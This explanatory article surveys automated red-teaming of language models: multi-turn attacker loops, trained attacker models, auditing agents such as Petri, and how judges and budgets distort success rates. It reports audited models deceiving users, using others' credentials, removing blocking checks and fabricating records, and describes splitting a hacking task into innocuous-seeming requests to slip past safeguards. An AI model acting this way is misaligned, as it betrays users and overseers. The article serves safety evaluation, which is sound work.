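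## How do conversational agents search for safety failures?

Conversational agents search for safety failures by trial and error, using each reply from the target model to choose their next message.

### From human testers to model-written tests

People searched for safety failures before conversational agents did. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and tried to make them say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts, most of them one to four turns long. After each message, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled their chances to catch a bad reply. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

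Models that Anthropic trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but the other models showed no such trend. A model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless did no better than a plain one, although the same kind of prompt had lowered toxicity on fixed tests. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts like those in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation.

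Red-teaming through open conversation also leaves gaps in coverage. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and nobody tried to get harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included code.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used an attacker language model to write test questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then flagged the chatbot's offensive replies. Given a one-line prompt, the attacker model wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them (over 18,000) drew an offensive reply.

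Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the attacker kept exploiting one weakness. A high success rate can therefore come from a narrow search, and a developer who wants to know all the ways a model fails may learn more from an attacker that searches more widely, even if it succeeds less often.

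Perez and colleagues also let the two models talk for up to eight turns, in 4,000 conversations per method. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. They conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and recommend ending such conversations early. But the attacker was provoking the target throughout, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the target's own earlier replies contributed. The experiments needed a classifier that could read the whole conversation, because Perspective and similar tools, which judged replies without the history, were too inaccurate.

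### The loop step by step

Later systems give the attacker a specific goal and more control over the conversation. With g for the test goal, N for the attacker's own record of everything it has tried, and Hₜ₋₁ for the conversation history as before, one pass has four steps:

1. The attacker A writes the next message: qₜ = A(g, Hₜ₋₁, N)
2. The target model M replies: rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)
3. The judge J scores the conversation against the goal: sₜ = J(g, Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ)
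4. A control rule looks at the score and the remaining budget, and decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

Retries and restarts remove turns from the conversation, but the attacker keeps a full record. The target model never receives the goal, the scores or the abandoned turns, so it responds to each new attempt as if it were the first.

An invented run with a budget of six replies shows the difference this makes.

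| Reply from the target | Turn in the conversation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | Continue |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0 | Retry |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | Continue |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 | Restart after turn 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | Continue |
| 6 | 3 | 0.9 | Stop |

The finished conversation has three turns, but the attacker needed six replies to produce it. Someone who read only the finished conversation would think the failure was easier to find than it was.

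### Why early turns are hard to score

The scores in the example stay near zero until the last reply. This is typical, because early turns may contain nothing harmful even when they make a later failure possible. An attacker that always picks the message with the best immediate score can therefore miss messages that would lead to a failure later.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. The state is the conversation history, the action is the next message, and the reward is a classifier's estimate of how harmful the reply is. The value of a history s is

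V(s) = E[R + γ × V(s′)]

where R is the reward for the next reply, s′ is the history after that reply, and E is the average over the possible messages and replies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the attacker can choose between two openings. The first draws a reply that scores 0.2, and later replies score nothing. The second scores nothing for two turns, then has a 50% chance of drawing a reply that scores 0.8. The second is the better choice because its value is 0.9² × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the first.

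Learning such values is difficult because the reward comes at the end, which leaves unclear which earlier messages contributed to it, and because the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited. Belaire and colleagues use two models. One chooses a general direction for each turn and learns from how the whole conversation develops. The other writes the message and is trained with estimates of how much each token contributed to the result, obtained by masking that token and scoring the message again.

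### Scripts, plans and adaptive agents

Multi-turn tests vary in how much they adapt to the target's replies. With a fixed script, the tester writes every message in advance and sends the same ones to every model. This takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but the messages can't respond to what the model says, so the conversation may stop making sense. In a planned conversation, the attacker sets out the stages beforehand but words each message to fit the target's last reply. A fully adaptive agent can also abandon the plan when a reply makes another approach more promising.

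Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, classify methods by what they learn from the target model:

- **Prior knowledge only:** The tests come from researchers or from a prompted model, without any contact with the target.
- **Offline interaction:** The attacker learns from conversations that it did not itself choose, such as a large collection of ordinary chats with the target. This family also includes a prompted model that reads the earlier turns before writing the next one.
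- **Online interaction:** The attacker tries its own messages on the target and improves them according to the results.

An agent counts as "online" if it can learn from the target's answer to the message it is currently choosing, and "offline" otherwise. An agent that rewinds and tries another message is therefore learning online, even if its weights never change. The labels are a little misleading, since an agent that responds to every reply can still count as offline.

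### Do adaptive searches find more than fixed tests?

Huang and colleagues compared the three families on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than any of the targets. In one task, it had to make the target take back a correct answer. In another, it had to make the target violate a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. Both tasks used conversations from existing test sets. In the third, the only one that concerns dangerous or abusive content, it had to make the target produce one of 574 listed harmful texts.

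The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the five target models.

| Method | Takes back a correct answer | Violates a stated preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed tests | 4.4 | 25.0 | Not tested |
| Prompted attacker, no learning | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Offline training | 10.4 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Online training, one message | 41.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
| Online training, two messages | 38.7 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

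The case for adaptive search is strongest in the first task. Llama 3.1 8B and two of the three Qwen3 models passed all of the fixed tests, which date from February 2024, and the largest Qwen3 failed 1.4%. Yet the online attacker made Llama take back a correct answer in about half of cases, so passing the fixed tests showed only that the model could handle those particular conversations.

On stated preferences, however, the fixed tests did better on average than either online version, and clearly better for three of the five models. The averages are rough because there were only 20 test cases, but they don't support the general claim that fixed tests find few or no failures. Huang and colleagues report headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% for online methods, but these use the better of the two online versions for each target model, so no single version achieved all three.

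Online training needed a few thousand replies from the target for each task. Offline training used about 140,000 chats per target, but a developer can reuse the trained attacker for many goals. Huang and colleagues think this could make offline training more efficient for someone testing more than a hundred goals.

The comparison favours the online attacker because, unlike the fixed tests, it practised on the target. In the first task, it also practised on the same 73 questions used in the test. This is reasonable for finding failures, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them.

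Writing two messages instead of one cut the average success rate on harmful text by more than half. Part of the reason may lie in how the attacker learns. Huang and colleagues describe a method that samples several conversations from the same starting point and gives each one a learning signal of

(r − μ) / σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r within the group. If two of eight conversations succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the successes get a signal of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Every attacker message in a successful conversation gets the same +1.73, including one that contributed nothing. Longer conversations contain more such messages, which makes the useful ones harder to identify. The drop therefore reflects the difficulty of training this attacker at least as much as the safety of the target models.

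As in the Gopher experiments, online training tended to settle on a single pattern. In the first task, one pattern accounted for a success rate of 51.6%. Attackers that each trained on a different example found different patterns, so several separate searches can find more patterns than one long search.

### Auditing agents

The attackers described so far look for one specified failure. An auditing agent explores many kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight, and it also creates the situation in which the misconduct could happen. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind, and its name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of its current documentation, describes an audit as follows:

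1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that describes a scenario and the behaviour to test.
2. The auditor, a language model, turns the seed into standing instructions for the target, a set of simulated tools and an opening message.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. No real program runs, because the auditor makes up the tool's output.
4. The auditor reads what the target did and sends another message or tool result. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different branch.
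5. The audit ends when the auditor stops it or the conversation reaches the turn limit.
6. A judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behaviour. It has to cite the messages that support each score.

In one of the supplied scenarios, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode, and the judge assesses whether the target encourages the user's reckless plans. The auditor can roll back the conversation and describe the plans differently to check whether the target's caution depends on the wording.

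Unlike the general loop, Petri has its judge read the transcript only after the conversation ends, so no score guides the search. The auditor has to decide whether a branch is promising, and early versions were bad at this. Some auditors gave up after one refusal, while others pressed the target until the result had little to do with its natural behaviour. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as auditor, it mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time. The current judge therefore also scores the audit, checking whether the auditor carried out the scenario, got stuck in a loop or produced something implausible.

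For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users more often. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because many scenarios give the target no opportunity for a particular kind of misconduct, which lowers the average score for that misconduct.

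### Making the simulation believable

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and simulated users are easy to recognise. Anthropic compared the auditors' messages with real chats and found that the auditors asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove such clues. A second model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The developers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the checker alone and 21.7% for the revised scenarios alone. These figures don't include cases where a model noticed the test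 but didn't mention it.

Making the tests more realistic also made some failures harder to trigger. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but judging from the transcripts, some of them seem to have overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among routine material. A lower score in the more realistic test is therefore weak evidence that a model is more restrained.

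The same release added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the checker is now off by default, so the standard audit runs without it unless users turn it on. That audit has over 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and scores 38 dimensions.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A tool that compares a company's models with its competitors' is more credible if the company doesn't control it. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

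The third version came with two additions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension that tests a model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the instructions and tools it would have in actual use. This makes the test more realistic, but the auditor no longer controls the instructions or tools. The other addition, Bloom, examines a single behaviour in depth. It generates its own scenarios from a general description of the behaviour, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains.

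OpenAI's auditing agents, described in *How we measure alignment*, change a task or its environment, observe the model and adapt their next attempt. They look for failures that are too rare to turn up in normal use or too serious to wait for. So far they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and builds fixed tests from them to measure whether the next model still has the same failures.

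### What people still do

People still decide which failures these agents look for. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on one a person had written. Bloom automates more of this work, but someone still has to specify which behaviour to test. An agent with no scenario about a model concealing its mistakes from a user, for example, may never look for that behaviour.

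Researchers also have to read transcripts, because they can't tell from a score why a model did something. While using Petri, Anthropic's researchers noticed that models sometimes reported their fictional employer to outsiders. The researchers identified four possible causes from the transcripts, then varied them one at a time. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked independently and when the company's leaders were involved. Dramatic hints in the documents measurably affected only two models.

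In one scenario, the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was harmless. Models still sometimes reported it, though less often than they reported real wrongdoing. They seem to have been responding partly to the story's resemblance to a cover-up. A judge's score for "whistleblowing" would not have distinguished that response from a considered ethical decision.

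Even people find it hard to judge how serious a failure is. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when only the reviewers' ratings counted.

Some conversations also required knowledge that the crowdworkers may not have had. Someone without training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work, so they can't tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations for such cases.

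## Do longer conversations reveal failures that single prompts miss?

Longer conversations reveal failures that single prompts miss. The number of these failures is harder to estimate because most studies select or count conversations in ways that exaggerate the difference.

### The same goals in one message or several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 test conversations covering 2,665 harmful goals. Each conversation is a fixed script of two to six user messages. Three attacker models wrote new conversations, which the researchers tried on four open models. They kept a new conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge.

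For comparison, they had a separate attack generator write single prompts for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. The gains were largest in categories where single prompts seldom worked. In the five with the lowest single-prompt success rates, six-turn conversations raised the rate by up to 44.8%, apparently meaning percentage points.

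The comparison favours the conversations, which were in the benchmark because they had already worked on similar models. Choosing the five lowest categories also exaggerates the change, since they had the most room to rise and some probably scored low by chance.

Song and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer test in the same paper. Their trained attackers turned 50 harmful requests from another collection into conversations, apparently without discarding failed attempts. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

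| Target model | One message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

Conversations of two to six turns added between 3 and 13 points, far less than the headline figure. These gains are uncertain, because a rate of 8% is only four of the 50 requests. Going beyond six turns made no consistent difference, but the attackers had trained mostly on shorter conversations and strayed further from the original request in longer ones.

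Across the full benchmark, attacks through conversation succeeded most often for risky medical or financial advice, computer intrusion, phishing and child abuse, at 79% or more. The lowest rates, down to 60%, were for categories such as manipulation by AI systems. Risky advice made up 8% of the original goals but 25% of the finished conversations, which suggests that the attackers found it easier than other subjects. But harm is harder to define in this area. Agreement between two judges on one model's replies was 91% for financial theft and only 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice.

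The choice of judge can change the overall result just as much. LlamaGuard classified 83% of the conversations against the DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o-mini classified 27% as successful. In a sample checked by people, their ratings matched LlamaGuard's 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 13% of the time. The researchers tested GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, with 880 new conversations built against a smaller OpenAI model. LlamaGuard classified 32% of these as successful, and GPT-4o-mini classified 55% as successful.

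### Conversations that follow a failed single prompt

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* uses a different design, in which a conversation begins only if a single prompt hasn't worked. The test has 989 prompts about misconduct such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Nine models with up to 72 billion parameters answered each prompt once. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three judge models classified it that way. If it wasn't harmful, an attacker model that could read the judges' comments continued the conversation up to a fifth turn.

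The table shows six of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of prompts that got a safe answer at the first turn but a harmful one by the fifth.

| Target model | Harmful at turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 5 | Initially safe prompts that later failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 95.9% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 65.0% | 80.1% | 51% |
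| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 89.0% | 98.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 91.7% | 95.5% | 98.6% | 83% |

A safe first answer was weak evidence that a model would stay safe. Nemotron-3-Nano looked the safest of the nine models after one message, but by the fifth turn it had given harmful answers to almost all the prompts. These rates of harmful answers are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test's standing instructions encouraged the models to explain financial crime frankly.

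The figures for turn 5 are not the success rate of conversations in general, because the attacker never held a conversation about a prompt that had worked at once. If S is the share of prompts that work in one message and C is the share of the others that work later, the reported rate is

S + (1 − S) × C

For Nemotron-3-Nano, this is 0.533 + 0.467 × 0.912, or about 0.959. The result can't be lower than S, even if conversations are the weaker method overall. Suppose single prompts achieve 50 of 100 goals and conversations would achieve 30, including 20 of the same 50. This design would report a rise from 50% to 60%, although conversations alone would achieve only 30%. It measures the failures that conversations add, which helps a tester who already runs single prompts decide whether to run conversations too.

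The study also weights failures by severity. With the settings used, the score for one answer is

0.5 × a − 0.5 × h × w × (1 − 0.2 × d) − 0.1 × e

Here, a is the share of judges that classify the answer as a safe alternative, h the share that classify it as harmful, and d the share that find a legal or ethical disclaimer. Each judge that finds harm rates its severity as 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and w is the average of those ratings. The term e measures disagreement from 0 to 1. If all three judges agree, a high-severity answer scores −0.5, or −0.4 with a disclaimer. A low-severity answer scores −0.17, a plain refusal scores 0, and a safe alternative scores +0.5.

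The paper concludes that failures became more severe as well as more frequent, because the average score fell as the conversations went on. But the average would also fall if failures became more frequent and stayed equally severe. For Nemotron-3-Nano, failures became 80% more common between the first and fifth turns, while the score fell only from −0.211 to −0.266, a 26% change. This suggests that the later failures were milder on average, or that the judges agreed on them less.

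### Differences between languages

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 in seven languages. It used 1,485 opening messages, most written by language models, and ran each conversation for five turns. An attacker model wrote the later messages in English. Translation software translated them into the test language and the replies back into English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the English versions.

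The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least one harmful reply by the fifth turn.

| Language | Average of six models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.9 | 27.0 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| Spanish | 44.7 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| French | 48.5 | 31.4 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| German | 53.0 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Arabic | 59.0 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
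| Hindi | 65.8 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 71.1 | 65.4 | 62.9 | 58.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model in English, but its rate in Japanese was higher than any model's rate in English. Meta doesn't officially support Japanese or Arabic in these Llama models, though they can converse in both.

Singhania and colleagues excluded the two smallest models from their analysis of conversation length. For the other four, the average rate in English rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five. In Japanese it rose more, from 34% to 62%. Most of the increase came early. The second turn raised the rate by 30% to 40% of its previous value, depending on the language, and the fifth by only 5% to 7%.

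Poor translation probably doesn't explain much of the gap between languages. On a set of prompts with human translations, using machine translation instead changed the first-turn failure rate by less than five percentage points. Both Claude and Llama Guard 3 found more failures in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese than in the European languages. The absolute rates are less certain, because Llama Guard 3 found only about a fifth to a quarter as many failures as Claude did. Singhania and colleagues checked examples by hand and concluded that Llama Guard 3 had missed many harmful replies.

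### Developers' tests with simulated attackers

Anthropic tests new models on both single messages and conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

The table compares two recent models. The child-safety figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and the election figures come from the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises its tests. The models ran without standing instructions on the API, which developers use to build their own products. On claude.ai, the consumer service, Anthropic adds instructions that include safety guidance.

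| Model and subject | Setting | Safe replies to harmful single messages | Conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, child safety | API | 99.9% | 84% |
| Fable 5.1, child safety | claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |
| Haiku 5.5, elections | API | 100% | 99% |
| Haiku 5.5, elections | claude.ai | 100% | 98% |

The 16-point gap for child safety on the API shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on single messages and still fail in conversations. The gap doesn't measure the effect of length, because the two tests use different requests and standards, and one poor reply fails a whole conversation. It disappeared on claude.ai, so the instructions added there seem to prevent most of these failures. The election results also improved on those of the older Haiku 4.5, which handled 93% of the conversations appropriately on the API and 87% on claude.ai.

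Even long attacks don't always succeed. Anthropic built an automated attacker that can use up to 400 turns and rewind or restart the conversation. It completed most of a set of hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had given Fable 5 stricter classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the result reflects those classifiers as well as the model's own training.

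### Ordinary long conversations

Failures can also occur when nobody is trying to cause them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may become less effective as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

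OpenAI has since put the reliability of an updated GPT-5 above 95% in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognise danger that becomes clear only over several messages. In long test conversations, this training improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These two gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

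Anthropic publishes the rates themselves for conversations about suicide and self-harm. On claude.ai, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately throughout 82% of them, Opus 4.8 throughout 85%, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 throughout 90%, and Fable 5 throughout 96%. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 each gave safe replies to at least 99.8% of risky single messages on the same subject. The two tests differ here as well. The conversations also involve simulated users in difficult situations, so the rates don't show how often real conversations go wrong.

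Long tasks that a model carries out alone may present a similar problem. In an internal model designed to work for very long periods, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

### Why might safety weaken over a conversation?

A harmful request may be hard to recognise when its parts arrive in separate messages. The most direct evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. In 10 of the 11 possible failures it reported, testers divided a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim to the model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of these 10 attempts produced no working attack, and the other four needed a second, less capable model to complete the task.

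In one of those four cases, the testers spread the requests over several new conversations, so hiding the aim can work without a long conversation. A long history may even help a safeguard, because it contains more of the related requests. Another company, 10a Labs, found that classifiers much like Fable 5's could detect an attack once enough of its parts had appeared. For the same reason, OpenAI now keeps short notes on serious warning signs from earlier chats so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later one.

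Singhania and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that safety training contains few long conversations, especially in languages other than English. Their results fit this explanation, since English, Spanish, French and German had similar rates after one turn but diverged after the second, and German finished about seven points above English. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't examine the models' training data. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on short or long conversations and compare them.

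A model's earlier replies may also influence its later ones. In the multilingual tests, 29% of conversations began with a refusal, and only 6.6% of these later produced a harmful reply. The rate for all conversations was 54.7%, which implies about 74% for those that didn't begin with a refusal. The opening messages could explain much of this difference, because a model is likely to refuse a blunt request both at first and later, regardless of its earlier replies. To isolate the effect of the first reply, researchers would have to change that reply while keeping the user's messages the same.

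Song and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 tended to refuse briefly and end the discussion, while GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 often continued after a warning, which may have given the attacker more material to use. But an early refusal doesn't guarantee a safe conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The main rival explanation is that a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, even if its safety doesn't weaken. The financial and multilingual studies both count a failure at any turn, so their rates can't fall as turns are added. If every turn in English had an independent 21% chance of producing a harmful reply, 69% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one. The measured rate was 36%, so the rise from 21% doesn't show that later turns are riskier than the first. Testing this explanation requires giving single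 prompts and conversations the same interaction budget.

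## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Success rates and toxicity scores are fairly reliable for comparing models tested in the same way within one study. They are much less reliable for comparisons across studies, because the number of attempts, the choice of judge and the classifier version can each change a result more than the method being tested does.

### How the budget changes the result

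If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50.

Turns in one conversation aren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply to them. A refusal at turn 2 can make a refusal at turn 3 more likely, a helpful answer can make one less likely, and the attacker adapts to both. Separate conversations about the same goal are closer to independent, but an attacker that keeps a record of its failures can still learn from one conversation to the next.

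The formula also fails when some goals are harder than others, as the Claude Opus 4.5 figures suggested. Suppose attempts at half the goals succeed 10% of the time and attempts at the other half never succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but 10 attempts per goal achieve only 33% of the goals, and 50 attempts achieve 50%. A researcher therefore can't calculate the rate for 10 attempts from the rate for 50, and has to measure both.

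### Five attack methods under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with MT-JailBench. They ran five published attack methods under the two budgets described earlier, up to 50 and up to 10 interactions per goal. Each method came with its own judge, a language model with written instructions. They also made a second count that included only the successes that three such judges all confirmed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, in percent.

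| Method | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The rates ran from 24% to 81% under the original conditions, and from 8% to 25% with the small budget and three judges in agreement. Crescendo rose from last place to second in the ranking, and FITD fell from second to last.

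FITD's high success rate came mostly from a lenient judge. The smaller budget lowered the rate by less than 6 points, but the other judges classified about five sixths of its successes under the large budget as failures. ActorBreaker's success rate depended more on the budget and dropped by over half when the number of interactions fell. CoA's success rate depended heavily on both the budget and the judge.

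The new ranking is also uncertain. CoA leads ActorBreaker by only one goal in the last column. XTeaming's 25% has a margin of error of about seven points because there were only 159 goals, and Crescendo came first on the other three models tested. In a separate experiment with repeated full runs, Crescendo's way of writing messages reached a high rate within the first few runs. XTeaming's improved more slowly but ended at a similar level, so how the two compared depended on how many runs the researchers counted.

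Requiring three judges to agree is a strict standard, but it can still give wrong results. If each judge recognises 90% of the real successes and their errors are independent, all three will confirm only 73% of them. The judges are all language models, so they may also make the same mistakes, which requiring agreement wouldn't catch. If an attacker's own judge is lenient, the attacker can stop at a weak answer instead of trying for one that the other judges would accept. This may explain part of FITD's fall.

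Zhang and colleagues present their framework as a way to compare methods, not as an absolute measure of a model's safety. The rates for commercial models also reflect any filters the provider runs around the model.

### The end of Perspective API

Most toxicity studies, by contrast, share one judge, Perspective API, which its owner, Jigsaw, is about to shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or check an old score.

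Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a new classifier matches Perspective on those texts. But it can't provide Perspective scores for a new model's output, so a result from 2027 won't be directly comparable with the older ones in this literature.

Many of the older results weren't comparable with one another because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier from time to time without numbering the versions or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. Changes to the classifier alone reduced the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts above the toxicity threshold from 21,744 to 11,676.

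The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, listed toxicity results for 37 models, each scored when it joined the list. Although the benchmark had been running for only about six months, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions.

Researchers who test methods for reducing toxicity risk mistaking a change in the classifier for an improvement in the text. UDDIA, one such method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, they got 23.6%. A team that scored its own new outputs but copied a competitor's older figure from a paper could therefore have made its method look several points better, even if its text was no less toxic.

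Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation left out, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts fit within that limit, but a chatbot's reply is often longer, so an insult late in the reply could go unscored unless the researchers split the text. Scores also differed between languages. An abusive Hindi word received 0.10, while the same insult in English received 0.97, so a lower average in Hindi may reflect Perspective's scoring rather than the model's behavior.

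No existing tool directly replaces Perspective. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Guard models such as LlamaGuard take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that combines a fixed version with a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

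The tools tend to agree about which texts are worse. On a collection of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's service. But correlation doesn't make their scores interchangeable. If one classifier always gave half the score of another, their correlation would be 1, yet a text that scored 0.8 on one would score 0.4 on the other, and with a cutoff of 0.5 only one of them would classify it as toxic.

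### How accurate is a classifier?

Chern and colleagues, who ran the 2024 debate experiments, first tested classifiers on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.475. A classifier built for this kind of conversation scored 0.783, and one that Chern and colleagues trained scored 0.746.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. The formula is

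F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, compared Perspective's toxicity labels with human ratings and found a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. At those rates, for every 100 toxic replies, the classifier would catch 64 and wrongly flag about 57 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, is 0.58.

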